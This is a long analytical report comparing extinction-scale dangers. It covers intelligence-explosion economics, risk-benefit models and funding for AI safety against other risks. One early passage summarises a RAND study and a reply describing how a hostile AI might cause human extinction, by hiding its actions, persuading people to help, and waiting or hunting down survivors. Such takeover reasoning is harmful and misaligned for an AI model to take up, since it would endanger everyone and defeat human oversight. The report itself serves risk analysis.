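| Could survivors rebuild? | Probably | Probably, if some communities stay isolated | Probably | Yes after an accident, perhaps not after a loss of control |
| Speed | Hours for the attacks, years for the hunger afterwards | Months to years | Hours to days, then years of cold | Unknown, perhaps days to decades |
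| Can people reverse it? | They can end the war but not undo it | Largely, with isolation and vaccines | No, but skies clear within years | Only while they can still shut the system down |
| Large benefits? | No | No | No | Possibly enormous |

### From catastrophe to extinction

If a disaster killed 99% of people, about 80 million would remain, nearly as many as live in Germany today. Their descendants could eventually rebuild much of what was lost. Extinction would require killing those 80 million too, and they would be the hardest to reach.

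In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether AI could kill everyone. They hypothesised that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They set aside whether AI would try, and examined three tools it might use: nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

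Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone. They would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. A pandemic comes closer, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team concluded, however, that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly 100% of those infected, and that AI could spread it around the world quickly. AI would then have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but a few hundred megatons of much more potent greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic produced each year,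 would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The hypothesis therefore held for nuclear weapons but not clearly for the other two. Vermeer stresses that each route would be immensely difficult and that none could happen by accident. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions. It would also have to keep working without people, because causing extinction would take further action after society collapsed. Unlike a virus, which needs people to carry it, such an AI could keep looking for survivors.

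The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. One argument in the discussion is that an AI that had already taken control would not need to hurry. It could trick a few people into making weapons, or it could wait. Isolation protects people much less against an opponent that can wait for centuries. If this is right, taking control is harder than causing extinction afterwards, and Vermeer's team was studying the easier step. Another possible objection is that a superintelligence might invent tools that nobody has thought of. That may be true, but no study could rule it out, so it is weak evidence on its own.

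Loss of control would matter even if nobody died. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, lists "an irreversible loss of human control" among the risks of autonomous AI. People who had lost control to a superintelligence might be healthy and well fed but never make an important decision again, whereas the survivors of a nuclear war could still decide what to do next, despite terrible conditions.

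### A century in a decade

Superintelligence could also speed up every kind of research, including work on cures and weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in about ten years.

Their argument starts with how quickly the supply of AI labour was growing when they wrote. The computing power used to train leading models grew about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms made training about three times as efficient. Together these gains amount to more than a tenfold improvement each year. The cost of running a model of a given ability also fell about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grew 2.5 times. Companies could therefore run

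10 × 2.5 = 25

times as many AI workers of the same ability each year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

This growth has little effect on science while AI can do little research. It matters once AI reaches parity, when it contributes as much research thinking as all human scientists together. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades and could happen much sooner. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and other gains slow down, so AI research effort grows only fivefold a year, which is still about a ten-million-fold increase over ten years. They give roughly even odds to a faster scenario, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms in a feedback loop.

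More research effort doesn't produce progress in proportion. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and new ideas become harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics to allow for both:

growth rate of A = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, and A^2.4 makes further progress harder as technology advances. With effort growing at 4% a year, technology settles into growth of 1.25% a year. Making it grow ten times as fast requires an immediate 21.5-fold increase in effort, since 21.5^0.75 ≈ 10. Effort must then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty, which multiplies it by another 29 over a decade:

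21.5 × 29 ≈ 620

Making a century of progress in a decade needs roughly 600 times as much research effort. The conservative scenario provides ten million times as much, which in this model is enough for about three centuries of progress.

The argument depends on current trends lasting until parity, on AI being able to replace researchers in nearly all their thinking, and on governments not agreeing to slow it down. Its assumption most open to doubt is that thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Cells take time to grow, and researchers running drug trials have to wait to see whether patients recover. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by attributing 30% of research effort to physical labour and equipment, which they hold fixed. The required increase in thinking then rises from about 600-fold to 10,000-fold, still far below ten million. But in their formula, enough thinking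 can make up for almost any lack of equipment. In a footnote they try a less favourable formula, in which AI does the easily divided tasks first and the rest must wait for experiments. With that formula, ten million times the effort raises growth only slightly above the required rate, even before ideas become harder to find, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear".

David Thorstad's example of bottlenecks also gives a borderline result. If a tenth of research had to proceed at the old speed, research could go at most ten times faster, which is exactly a century of research in a decade. If the fraction were a quarter, research could go at most four times faster. So someone can reject an intelligence explosion and still expect a very fast decade, though the result depends on a fraction that nobody has measured.

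MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that slow fields don't determine the overall pace of technology. Great progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in particle physics. This is a good answer about the average pace, but a century of progress in mathematics won't cure cancer. Many of the hoped-for benefits are in medicine, which could be one of the slower fields.

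To show what such speed would mean for governments, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Technology would speed up while people went on thinking, meeting and voting at their usual pace, as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

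Industrial production could speed up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 robot that works five times the hours of an employee paid $50,000 a year. It would do $250,000 of work annually and cost perhaps $25,000 to run, so it would pay for itself in under six months. If robots could also build robots and factories, they think industrial output might double every few years or even months. Their calculation assumes the robot can do the employee's job, but in 2025 they judged general-purpose robots about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person".

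### How much risk would growth be worth?

If superintelligence might make people much richer, then giving it up has a cost. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The Stanford economist set out the calculation in a 2023 working paper. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year. With AI it grows by 10%, but there is a one-off probability δ that everyone dies when the technology is introduced. Society should accept the gamble if δ is below

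δ* = 1 − (total wellbeing without AI) / (total wellbeing with successful AI)

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number, γ, which also measures aversion to risk. When γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Jones sets this ceiling using the value Americans put on a year of life, which is about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. For γ = 2, this makes yearly wellbeing 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. An average American is therefore at 6 today and could never get beyond 7.

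Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and assumes that 1% of people die each year. Adding up wellbeing over all future years gives

without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 ≈ 341.7

δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 ≈ 4.9%

The same method gives the other cut-offs.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
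|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If growth is the only benefit, the acceptable risk falls from about a third to about 2% as γ rises. With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes that risk, because people in a rich country already have nearly all the wellbeing that wealth can give them. Longer lives have no such limit, so the cut-off for γ = 3 would rise from 1.9% to 26.5% if AI also halved the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change the chance of being alive.

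His cut-offs fall in the range where forecasters disagree. A society with γ = 3 that expected only faster growth would reject the gamble at the 3% risk that AI experts gave in the forecasting tournament, but accept it at the superforecasters' 0.38%. If it also expected mortality to halve, it would accept the gamble at either risk. The prospect of medical progress therefore does more to justify the risk than the prospect of wealth, though medical progress also depends on slow trials in patients. The comparison makes AI look slightly safer than it should, because the forecasts include the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence this century, whereas the model assumes that society adopts the technology.

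The model doesn't account for the fact that a poor person gains more from extra consumption than a rich one, and so has more reason to gamble. Jones also treats a certainty that a tenth of people die as exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone does. Many people think extinction is worse, and would set a lower cut-off. Nor does the model include the option of waiting until the technology is safer. If a few years' delay could reduce the risk from 4% to 1%, accepting 4% would be foolish even with a cut-off of 4.9%. Jones (2025) takes up the separate question of spending on risk reduction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

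Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the highest extinction risk worth accepting, depending on what AI brings. If AI brings only wealth, that cut-off falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because extinction would sacrifice an enormous future. If AI also halves mortality, future generations live longer too, and the cut-off exceeds 90% in one of Jones's examples. That result depends on a very low discount rate and a growing population. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

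### Longer lives, copied minds and extraterrestrials

Much longer lives are the main benefit in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will die without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep their chance of dying each year as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. They would then live for about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

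(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is based on an average. At a risk that high, everyone would probably die, and the average rises only because, in the unlikely event that people survived, they would live so long. Bostrom also models cases in which extra years gradually lose value and society can wait for safer methods, and he usually finds that a delay of less than ten years is best. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for moving fast "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Much of the disagreement is about whether to count future generations. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, but notes that in 2003 he counted future generations too, and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

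Lengthening lives through ordinary medicine would carry few of the dangers of superintelligence. The change would be gradual, so governments could adjust pensions and retirement ages as it happened. If the number of births each year stayed constant and lives doubled in length, the population would eventually double, but a dictator who no longer aged would be a more serious problem.

Brain emulation would be much more like superintelligence. A company that could run one good researcher as software could run a million copies, so the argument for a century of progress in a decade would apply to them too. The copies would start with human motives, which might make them easier to understand but would not make them trustworthy. Bostrom thinks the person copied might live vastly longer, because backups could survive the body.

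Contact with extraterrestrials could mean anything from an old radio signal to an arrival. A signal would kill nobody directly, and people would have years to study it, though they could not forget what they had learned. An arrival could be as dangerous or as beneficial as superintelligence, because the visitors might be far more capable than us. People have much less influence over whether either happens than they have over AI.

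### Making other dangers better or worse

A superintelligence that did what people wanted could reduce other civilisation-scale dangers. Bostrom suggests that it could warn leaders about the consequences of their decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. He argues that going without superintelligence also carries risks, which he expects to grow as other technologies become more powerful.

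The same abilities could make other dangers worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse list new bioweapons and swarms of armed drones among the possible products of a decade of very rapid progress. They point out that an economy with vastly more factories could make a thousand times as many nuclear warheads. Such rapid growth might also shift power towards authoritarian countries, if they were willing to reinvest more of their output. Some of these dangers could appear before superintelligence is available to help with them.

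RAND's *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* is more reassuring. Its researchers think AI is unlikely to start a major war directly, because nuclear deterrence still discourages attack and leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them. That is plausible while leaders have days to think, but it might not hold if events moved ten times faster, which would shorten the 13-day Cuban missile crisis to about 31 hours.

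In a rough comparison using Toby Ord's estimates, superintelligence would add more risk than it could remove. AI accounts for 10 of the 16.7 percentage points in his estimate of total risk, so even a superintelligence that removed every other danger would reduce the risk by at most about 7 points. In the superforecasters' extinction forecasts, causes other than AI account for about 0.6 percentage points, which is more than AI does. By those forecasts, superintelligence could make humanity safer overall if it came early enough to prevent most of the other risk.

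Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases. These measures would make it harder for an AI to kill everyone, and they would reduce other dangers even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

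## How much money, staff and institutional support does each danger receive?

Government departments or international agencies already support most of the measures that Michael Vermeer recommends. Inspectors check nuclear material, laboratories track influenza and diplomats negotiate limits on greenhouse gases. The amount of effort varies enormously between dangers and doesn't match the forecasts of risk.

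The figures in the table are for 2025 or 2026, except those for climate, which are for 2024. The figures for asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and volcanoes cover mainly the United States, which publishes detailed budgets, so the world totals are higher.

| Danger | Yearly spending on reducing it | People working on it | Standing international body | Binding treaty | Agreed warning system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
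| Asteroids | About $300 million (NASA) | Probably hundreds | International Asteroid Warning Network | None on deflection | Yes, once the chance of an impact passes 1% |
| Pandemics | About $2.8 billion (three US programmes) | Thousands at least | World Health Organization (WHO) | International Health Regulations; Pandemic Agreement not yet in force | Yes, countries must report within 24 hours |
| Nuclear war | About $2.4 billion (US non-proliferation) and $0.5 billion (International Atomic Energy Agency) | About 2,500 at the Agency | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Non-Proliferation Treaty; New START expired in 2026 | Hotlines and launch notices between some countries |
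| Climate change | About $2 trillion, mostly investment | About 16 million in renewable energy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | UN climate convention; Paris Agreement | Regular IPCC assessments |
| Supervolcanoes | Under $40 million (US, all volcanoes) | No separate workforce | World Organization of Volcano Observatories | None | Ash warnings for aircraft |
| Superintelligence | About $0.6 billion in grants in 2025, perhaps $1.9 billion in 2026 | About 1,100 at specialist organisations | UN scientific panel, advisory only | None | None worldwide |

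The headcounts are the weakest figures in the table. The asteroid figure is only an order-of-magnitude guess, and the climate change figure, from the International Renewable Energy Agency, includes all solar panel installers.

### Asteroids and volcanoes

NASA's planetary defence budget was about $40 million in 2014. It has since grown roughly sevenfold, and most of it now pays for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, but fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres.

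NASA has also shown that it can move an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 its DART spacecraft, which weighed about 580 kg, hit Dimorphos, an asteroid some 160 metres across that circles a larger one. NASA had defined success as shortening Dimorphos's orbit by at least 73 seconds. The collision shortened it by 33 minutes, because debris flew off the surface and pushed the asteroid like the exhaust of a rocket. The mission cost about $325 million.

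Even so, the collision changed the asteroid's speed by less than 3 millimetres per second. Suppose a spacecraft gave the same push to a similar asteroid ten years before it was due to hit Earth. In a straight line the asteroid would end up

0.0027 m/s × 315 million s ≈ 850 km

from where it would otherwise have been, and perhaps three times as far once we allow for its orbit around the Sun. Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, so a single DART might not be enough. This is why the money goes mainly into searching, since every extra year of warning makes the same push more effective.

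A UN recommendation led to the creation of two international groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues warnings, as it did for asteroid 2024 YR4, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group advises on what to launch. Neither can order a country to act, and no treaty settles who would decide whether to deflect an asteroid or who would pay if a failed attempt moved the impact from one country to another.

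Preparation for supereruptions receives much less support than asteroid defence, although a supereruption is several hundred times more likely than the impact of an asteroid big enough to devastate the world. The American volcano-monitoring programme costs under $40 million a year and mainly covers ordinary eruptions. Nine centres around the world warn pilots about ash. Governments have no agreed plan for food supplies if an eruption dimmed the sun for several years, and the volcanologists Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani complained in *Nature* in 2022 that there was no large-scale investment in such preparation. Part of the reason must be that engineers know how to deflect an asteroid but have no proven way to stop an eruption.

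### Pandemics

Pandemics have the oldest institutions and, on paper, strong rules. The International Health Regulations bind almost every country and require a government to tell the WHO about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but the WHO cannot punish a government that fails to do so. The WHO's budget for all its work, not only outbreaks, is about $2.1 billion a year, and was cut after the United States, the organisation's largest donor, decided to leave. The $2.8 billion in the table pays for American vaccines, drugs and stockpiles.

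Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation that began during Covid-19. It commits them to prevention, to sharing technology and to a fairer distribution of vaccines. They left the hardest issue to a later annex, which must set out how countries will share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and what they will get in return. In a pandemic, participating drug companies would offer the WHO a fifth of their vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of that as a donation. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, which the WHO's assembly wanted by May 2026. The agreement will then take effect only after 60 countries ratify it.

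Forecasters worry more about engineered pathogens than natural ones, but the rules for the engineered ones are weaker. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors and only a handful of officials in Geneva to support it.

### Nuclear war

The IAEA is an example of inspection that governments take seriously. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the IAEA checks that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium from reactors to bombs. Its inspectors make about 3,000 visits a year. They compare a plant's records with what is there, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. A second organisation runs more than 300 stations that monitor for nuclear tests, which detected all six of North Korea's, although the treaty banning tests has never come into force.

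Of these dangers, nuclear weapons have the most developed verification system, but that system has been shrinking. The IAEA does not limit the arsenals of countries that already have nuclear weapons. New START limited those of the United States and Russia, capping each at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowing up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

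People also disagree about what counts as reducing the danger. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates that the nine nuclear powers spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. Campaigners think this spending increases the danger, while a defence minister who believes in deterrence would say it prevents war. Depending on who is right, the world spends either about $3 billion or more than $100 billion a year on reducing the danger of nuclear war. The same problem arises with AI, because some of the companies building it say that they make it safe by building it.

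### Climate change

Climate change receives far more than everything else in the table put together. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, estimates that climate finance passed $2 trillion in 2024. That figure includes solar farms built for profit and electric cars that people bought because they liked them, so it isn't a budget for averting catastrophe. Only a few per cent of it pays for adapting to a hotter world. An equally broad definition for AI would include a company's spending on any system that happened to be safer than the one it replaced.

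The IPCC itself is tiny by comparison. Governments founded it in 1988, and its budget is in the low millions of dollars, about the same as that of the small American centre that tests AI models. Several hundred unpaid scientists review published research, and governments then approve the summaries line by line. This procedure gives the IPCC influence that money alone wouldn't buy. Approval is slow and probably makes the wording more cautious, but afterwards no government can easily disown the findings.

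Treaties can also lose members, as the Paris Agreement did when the United States left for the second time in January 2026. The agreement obliges countries to set targets and report on them, but not to meet them.

### Grants and people for AI safety

Most of the traceable money for preparing for superintelligence comes from philanthropists. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by the charitable grants platform Manifund, lists 13 funders of AI safety. The amounts add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the amounts are Manifund's best guesses, and the totals include some money twice because large funders give to smaller ones that pass it on.

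The total for 2026 is probably also too high because it includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the amount it plans to spend on all catastrophic risks, including biological ones. If Coefficient gave AI only the $409 million that Manifund counts for 2025, the total would fall to about $1.26 billion. Another $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society resilient to AI, but it had not published a list of them by November. However, Coefficient's public database omits some very large grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution.

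Even the lower figure is more than double the year before. But the field depends on very few donors. Coefficient supplied 72% of the 2025 total, and most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also partly finances two other funds on the list. Philanthropists can withdraw money faster than a parliament can repeal a programme, and some announced money never arrives. The Navigation Fund once promised $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund believes this did not materialise.

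AI safety may receive much more philanthropic money. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate that philanthropists may soon have about $370 billion in assets and could give away between $37 billion and $100 billion a year. He then asks how much would remain for AI safety after allowing for assets that are hard to sell, slow to leave foundations or meant for other causes. If even 5% of the lower figure reached the field, it would receive another $1.85 billion a year, enough to double its funding.

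Staff numbers have grown more slowly. By one count of specialist organisations, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research and the other 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. The same method gave about 400 in 2022. The count relies on organisations' websites and guesswork, and it undercounts some groups and overcounts others. It lists 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had nearer 18, and 25 at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where perhaps a quarter of those worked on advanced AI. It also misses many academics, especially in China, who work on safety without using the label. A broader definition would probably give a few thousand people.

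If grants do more than double in a year while experienced researchers take years to train, the field may stop being short of money. Some people in the field say it couldn't usefully spend billions of dollars on research because too few people can lead new teams. But when a small fund called grantmaking.ai offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and the money covered 33 at about $30,000 each. So the field may have plenty of small projects to fund but too few people to run big ones.

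### National institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest government body devoted to testing advanced AI. The science department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million (about $80 million) a year until 2030, a budget that would shrink after inflation. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Spread evenly over the four years to 2030, that would raise the annual budget by half, to £90 million. DSIT reports that the Institute employs more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models. Access agreements with the main developers let it examine some models before their public release.

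The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. It received $10 million of the $55 million that Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for AI work, according to a letter from members of Congress (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). That is about an eighth of what Britain spends, though most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration has since asked for the centre's funding to rise to $28 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents this increase as part of a plan that would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Besides safety work such as testing AI for cyber, chemical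 and biological threats, the requested money would pay for promoting the adoption of American AI abroad.

The centre also has problems that money would not solve. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence. Both could happen, but the centre does little for public confidence if nobody outside government can read its findings.

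The centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could mislead people about its work. The name of the "Super Intelligence Force", which CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported in October, could mislead them in the same way. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so neither name is evidence that anyone in the American government is working on AI that far surpasses people.

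### Scientific panels on AI

AI now has two international scientific assessments, both very new. The first, the *International AI Safety Report*, came out of Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. It published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and shorter updates in between. Around 30 governments nominate advisers, but Bengio's writers decide what it contains. This makes the report quicker to produce and probably franker than the IPCC's reports, but also easier for governments to ignore.

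The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries, and it reports every year. Its remit excludes military uses, so it can't examine some of the ways AI could make a war more likely. A panel like this can foresee a danger and perhaps help governments agree that it exists, but it has no authority to inspect laboratories, and no country has to warn the others when a system escapes control.

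The remaining gap is therefore more in enforcement than in science. The IAEA can report that a country has broken its promises only because the country first made promises that inspectors could check, and no equivalent promises exist yet for AI.

### What counts as safety work

The size of the effort depends most on how it is defined. These are some reasonable figures for spending.

| What is counted | Amount | Who says so |
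|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's grants for technical safety, security and training, 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient |
| Grants from the 13 listed funders, 2025 | $566 million | Sum of Manifund's figures |
| Grants from the same funders, 2026 | Up to $1.85 billion | The same, partly guesses |
| Britain's October 2026 package for AI security | £415 million, or about $555 million | techUK's breakdown |
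| 5% of Anthropic's yearly operating expenses | $600 million | Illustration only |

The British package shows how a broad definition of AI security raises the total. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the industry group techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security, but only £120 million of that goes to the AI Security Institute, with £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence. Including the biosecurity money in both AI and pandemic spending would count it twice. The budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit will investigate and respond to AI agents that go rogue, a task on which governments had previously spent very little.

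Nobody can say how much of the present spending is preparation for superintelligence, because nobody knows how much of the work on current models will carry over to later ones. Some methods may, such as interpretability, the attempt to read what a model is computing from its internal workings. Counting only work on superintelligence itself is therefore too strict, and would exclude most of what the institutes do. It would also give a much smaller total. In the 2025 count, only eight people at active organisations worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how a highly capable agent would reason and choose.

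Company spending makes the biggest difference. The companies publish no comparable figures for safety, so outsiders have to count people. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds 300 or 400 people. If each cost $1 million a year, including a good salary and some computing, the total would be perhaps $400 million, nearly as much as Coefficient gave.

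But Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year, according to Reuters. If 5% of that went on anything that made its models safer, the company spent more on safety than all 13 funders together. Whether 5% is too high or too low depends on which engineers are counted as working on safety. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, began partly as safety research, but it also turned raw language models into products that people would pay for. An engineer improving this technique may be helping to prevent a catastrophe or only making the product more pleasant to use.

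One way to judge whether work is neglected is to ask whether it would happen without outside support. A company has a commercial reason to stop its model from insulting customers, so that work is better left out when testing for neglect. The company has much less reason to study a failure that would appear only in systems several generations away, or to publish findings that would delay its own release. Grants and public institutes can add work of this second kind.

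### Safety spending against spending on AI

Campaigners often ignore these difficulties and give a ratio of safety spending to AI investment. The 2020 comparison is between about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI and the billions companies spent on making AI more capable. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites the economists Growiec and Prettner for these figures. More recently, an opinion article in The Business Times, whose title translates as *Humanity Is Not Yet Prepared for the Coming Intelligence Explosion*, put safety spending at perhaps a hundredth of investment in AI.

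The same article predicts that this investment will reach $3 trillion, a hundred times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for roughly $30 billion in today's money. A hundredth of $3 trillion is $30 billion, which funders would need 16 years to give at the 2026 rate. The ratio is less exact than it sounds, because the two round numbers are consistent only if companies spend a great deal on safety or the investment is spread over many years.

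AI differs from the other dangers on the list in its financial incentives. On the book website If Anyone Builds It, *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* points out that investors don't put tens of billions of dollars into creating superviruses, and that no companies are racing to build ever larger nuclear weapons for profit. With AI, a large part of the economy is paying to bring the supposed danger closer. This difference holds even if a reader doubts the website's claim that an American child is likelier to die from AI than to finish high school.

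The ratio doesn't measure how much safety funding is needed. It worsens when a company builds another data centre and improves when investors cut their spending, even if the amount of safety research stays the same. Data centres are expensive because chips and electricity are expensive, and nothing suggests that making an AI system safe must cost a fixed share of what it costs to build. Asteroids have no such ratio, since nobody spends money creating that danger, so NASA has to decide how many telescopes to buy on other grounds.

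A better argument lies behind the ratio, and it concerns time. The safety work completed before superintelligence arrives is

work done = yearly spending × years remaining

Suppose superintelligence is ten years away and the world spends $2 billion a year on safety research, for a total of $20 billion. If heavy investment in AI shortens the time to six years, safety spending must rise to about $3.3 billion a year to reach the same total. AI spending therefore matters to someone planning safety research because it can change when superintelligence arrives. If another $100 billion of data centres did not bring that date closer, they would give no reason to spend more on safety, even if safety spending fell relative to AI spending. This calculation treats a dollar spent in year one as equal to a dollar spent in year six, which is doubtful because some experiments may be possible only on later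 models.

### Is superintelligence neglected?

In 2014 the danger from superintelligence received much less money than the danger from asteroids. Stephen Hawking and three colleagues complained that year that little serious research on superintelligence existed outside small non-profit institutes, and named four: Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. The four together spent a few million dollars a year, only part of it on AI, while NASA had $40 million for asteroids. No government had an AI safety institute, and no international panel studied the subject.

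Of those four, the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has since turned from research to advocacy. By 2025, grants for AI safety were larger than NASA's budget for asteroids. The number of studies of global catastrophic and existential risk rose from about 10 in 2010 to about 150 in 2023, the *Economic Analysis* reports, and their main subject has shifted to AI in the past decade. Funders who already care about extinction now favour AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million, found that 86% went to AI and 7% to biology.

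Claims of extreme neglect often rest on older numbers. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post, put world spending in 2024 at just over $100 million (OOMs are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). It compared this with Charles Jones's economic model of how much preparation is worth paying for, and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The model may or may not be right, but with $1.85 billion in place of $100 million, the same comparison gives a factor of about 160 to 800. The two spending figures use different definitions, so the difference between them isn't all growth. A factor of 160 would still be enormous, but the whole range is now below three orders of magnitude.

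To judge whether a danger is neglected, we have to compare spending with risk. The next table divides yearly spending on each danger by the median risk forecast from superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The AI figures include grants and spending by the British and American institutes, but not spending by companies.

| Danger | Yearly spending | Per percentage point of extinction risk by 2100 | Per percentage point of risk that 10% of people die |
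|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025 | $0.66 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.3 billion |
| AI, 2026 | $1.94 billion | $5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Nuclear war | $2.9 billion | $39 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Pandemics | $2.8 billion | $230 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Asteroids and volcanoes | $0.34 billion | $79 billion | $7 billion |

AI receives by far the least support relative to its estimated extinction risk, even in 2026 and even using the forecasts of people who were not very worried about it. AI would receive as much support as nuclear war per point of extinction risk only if its chance of causing extinction by 2100 were about 0.05%. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%.

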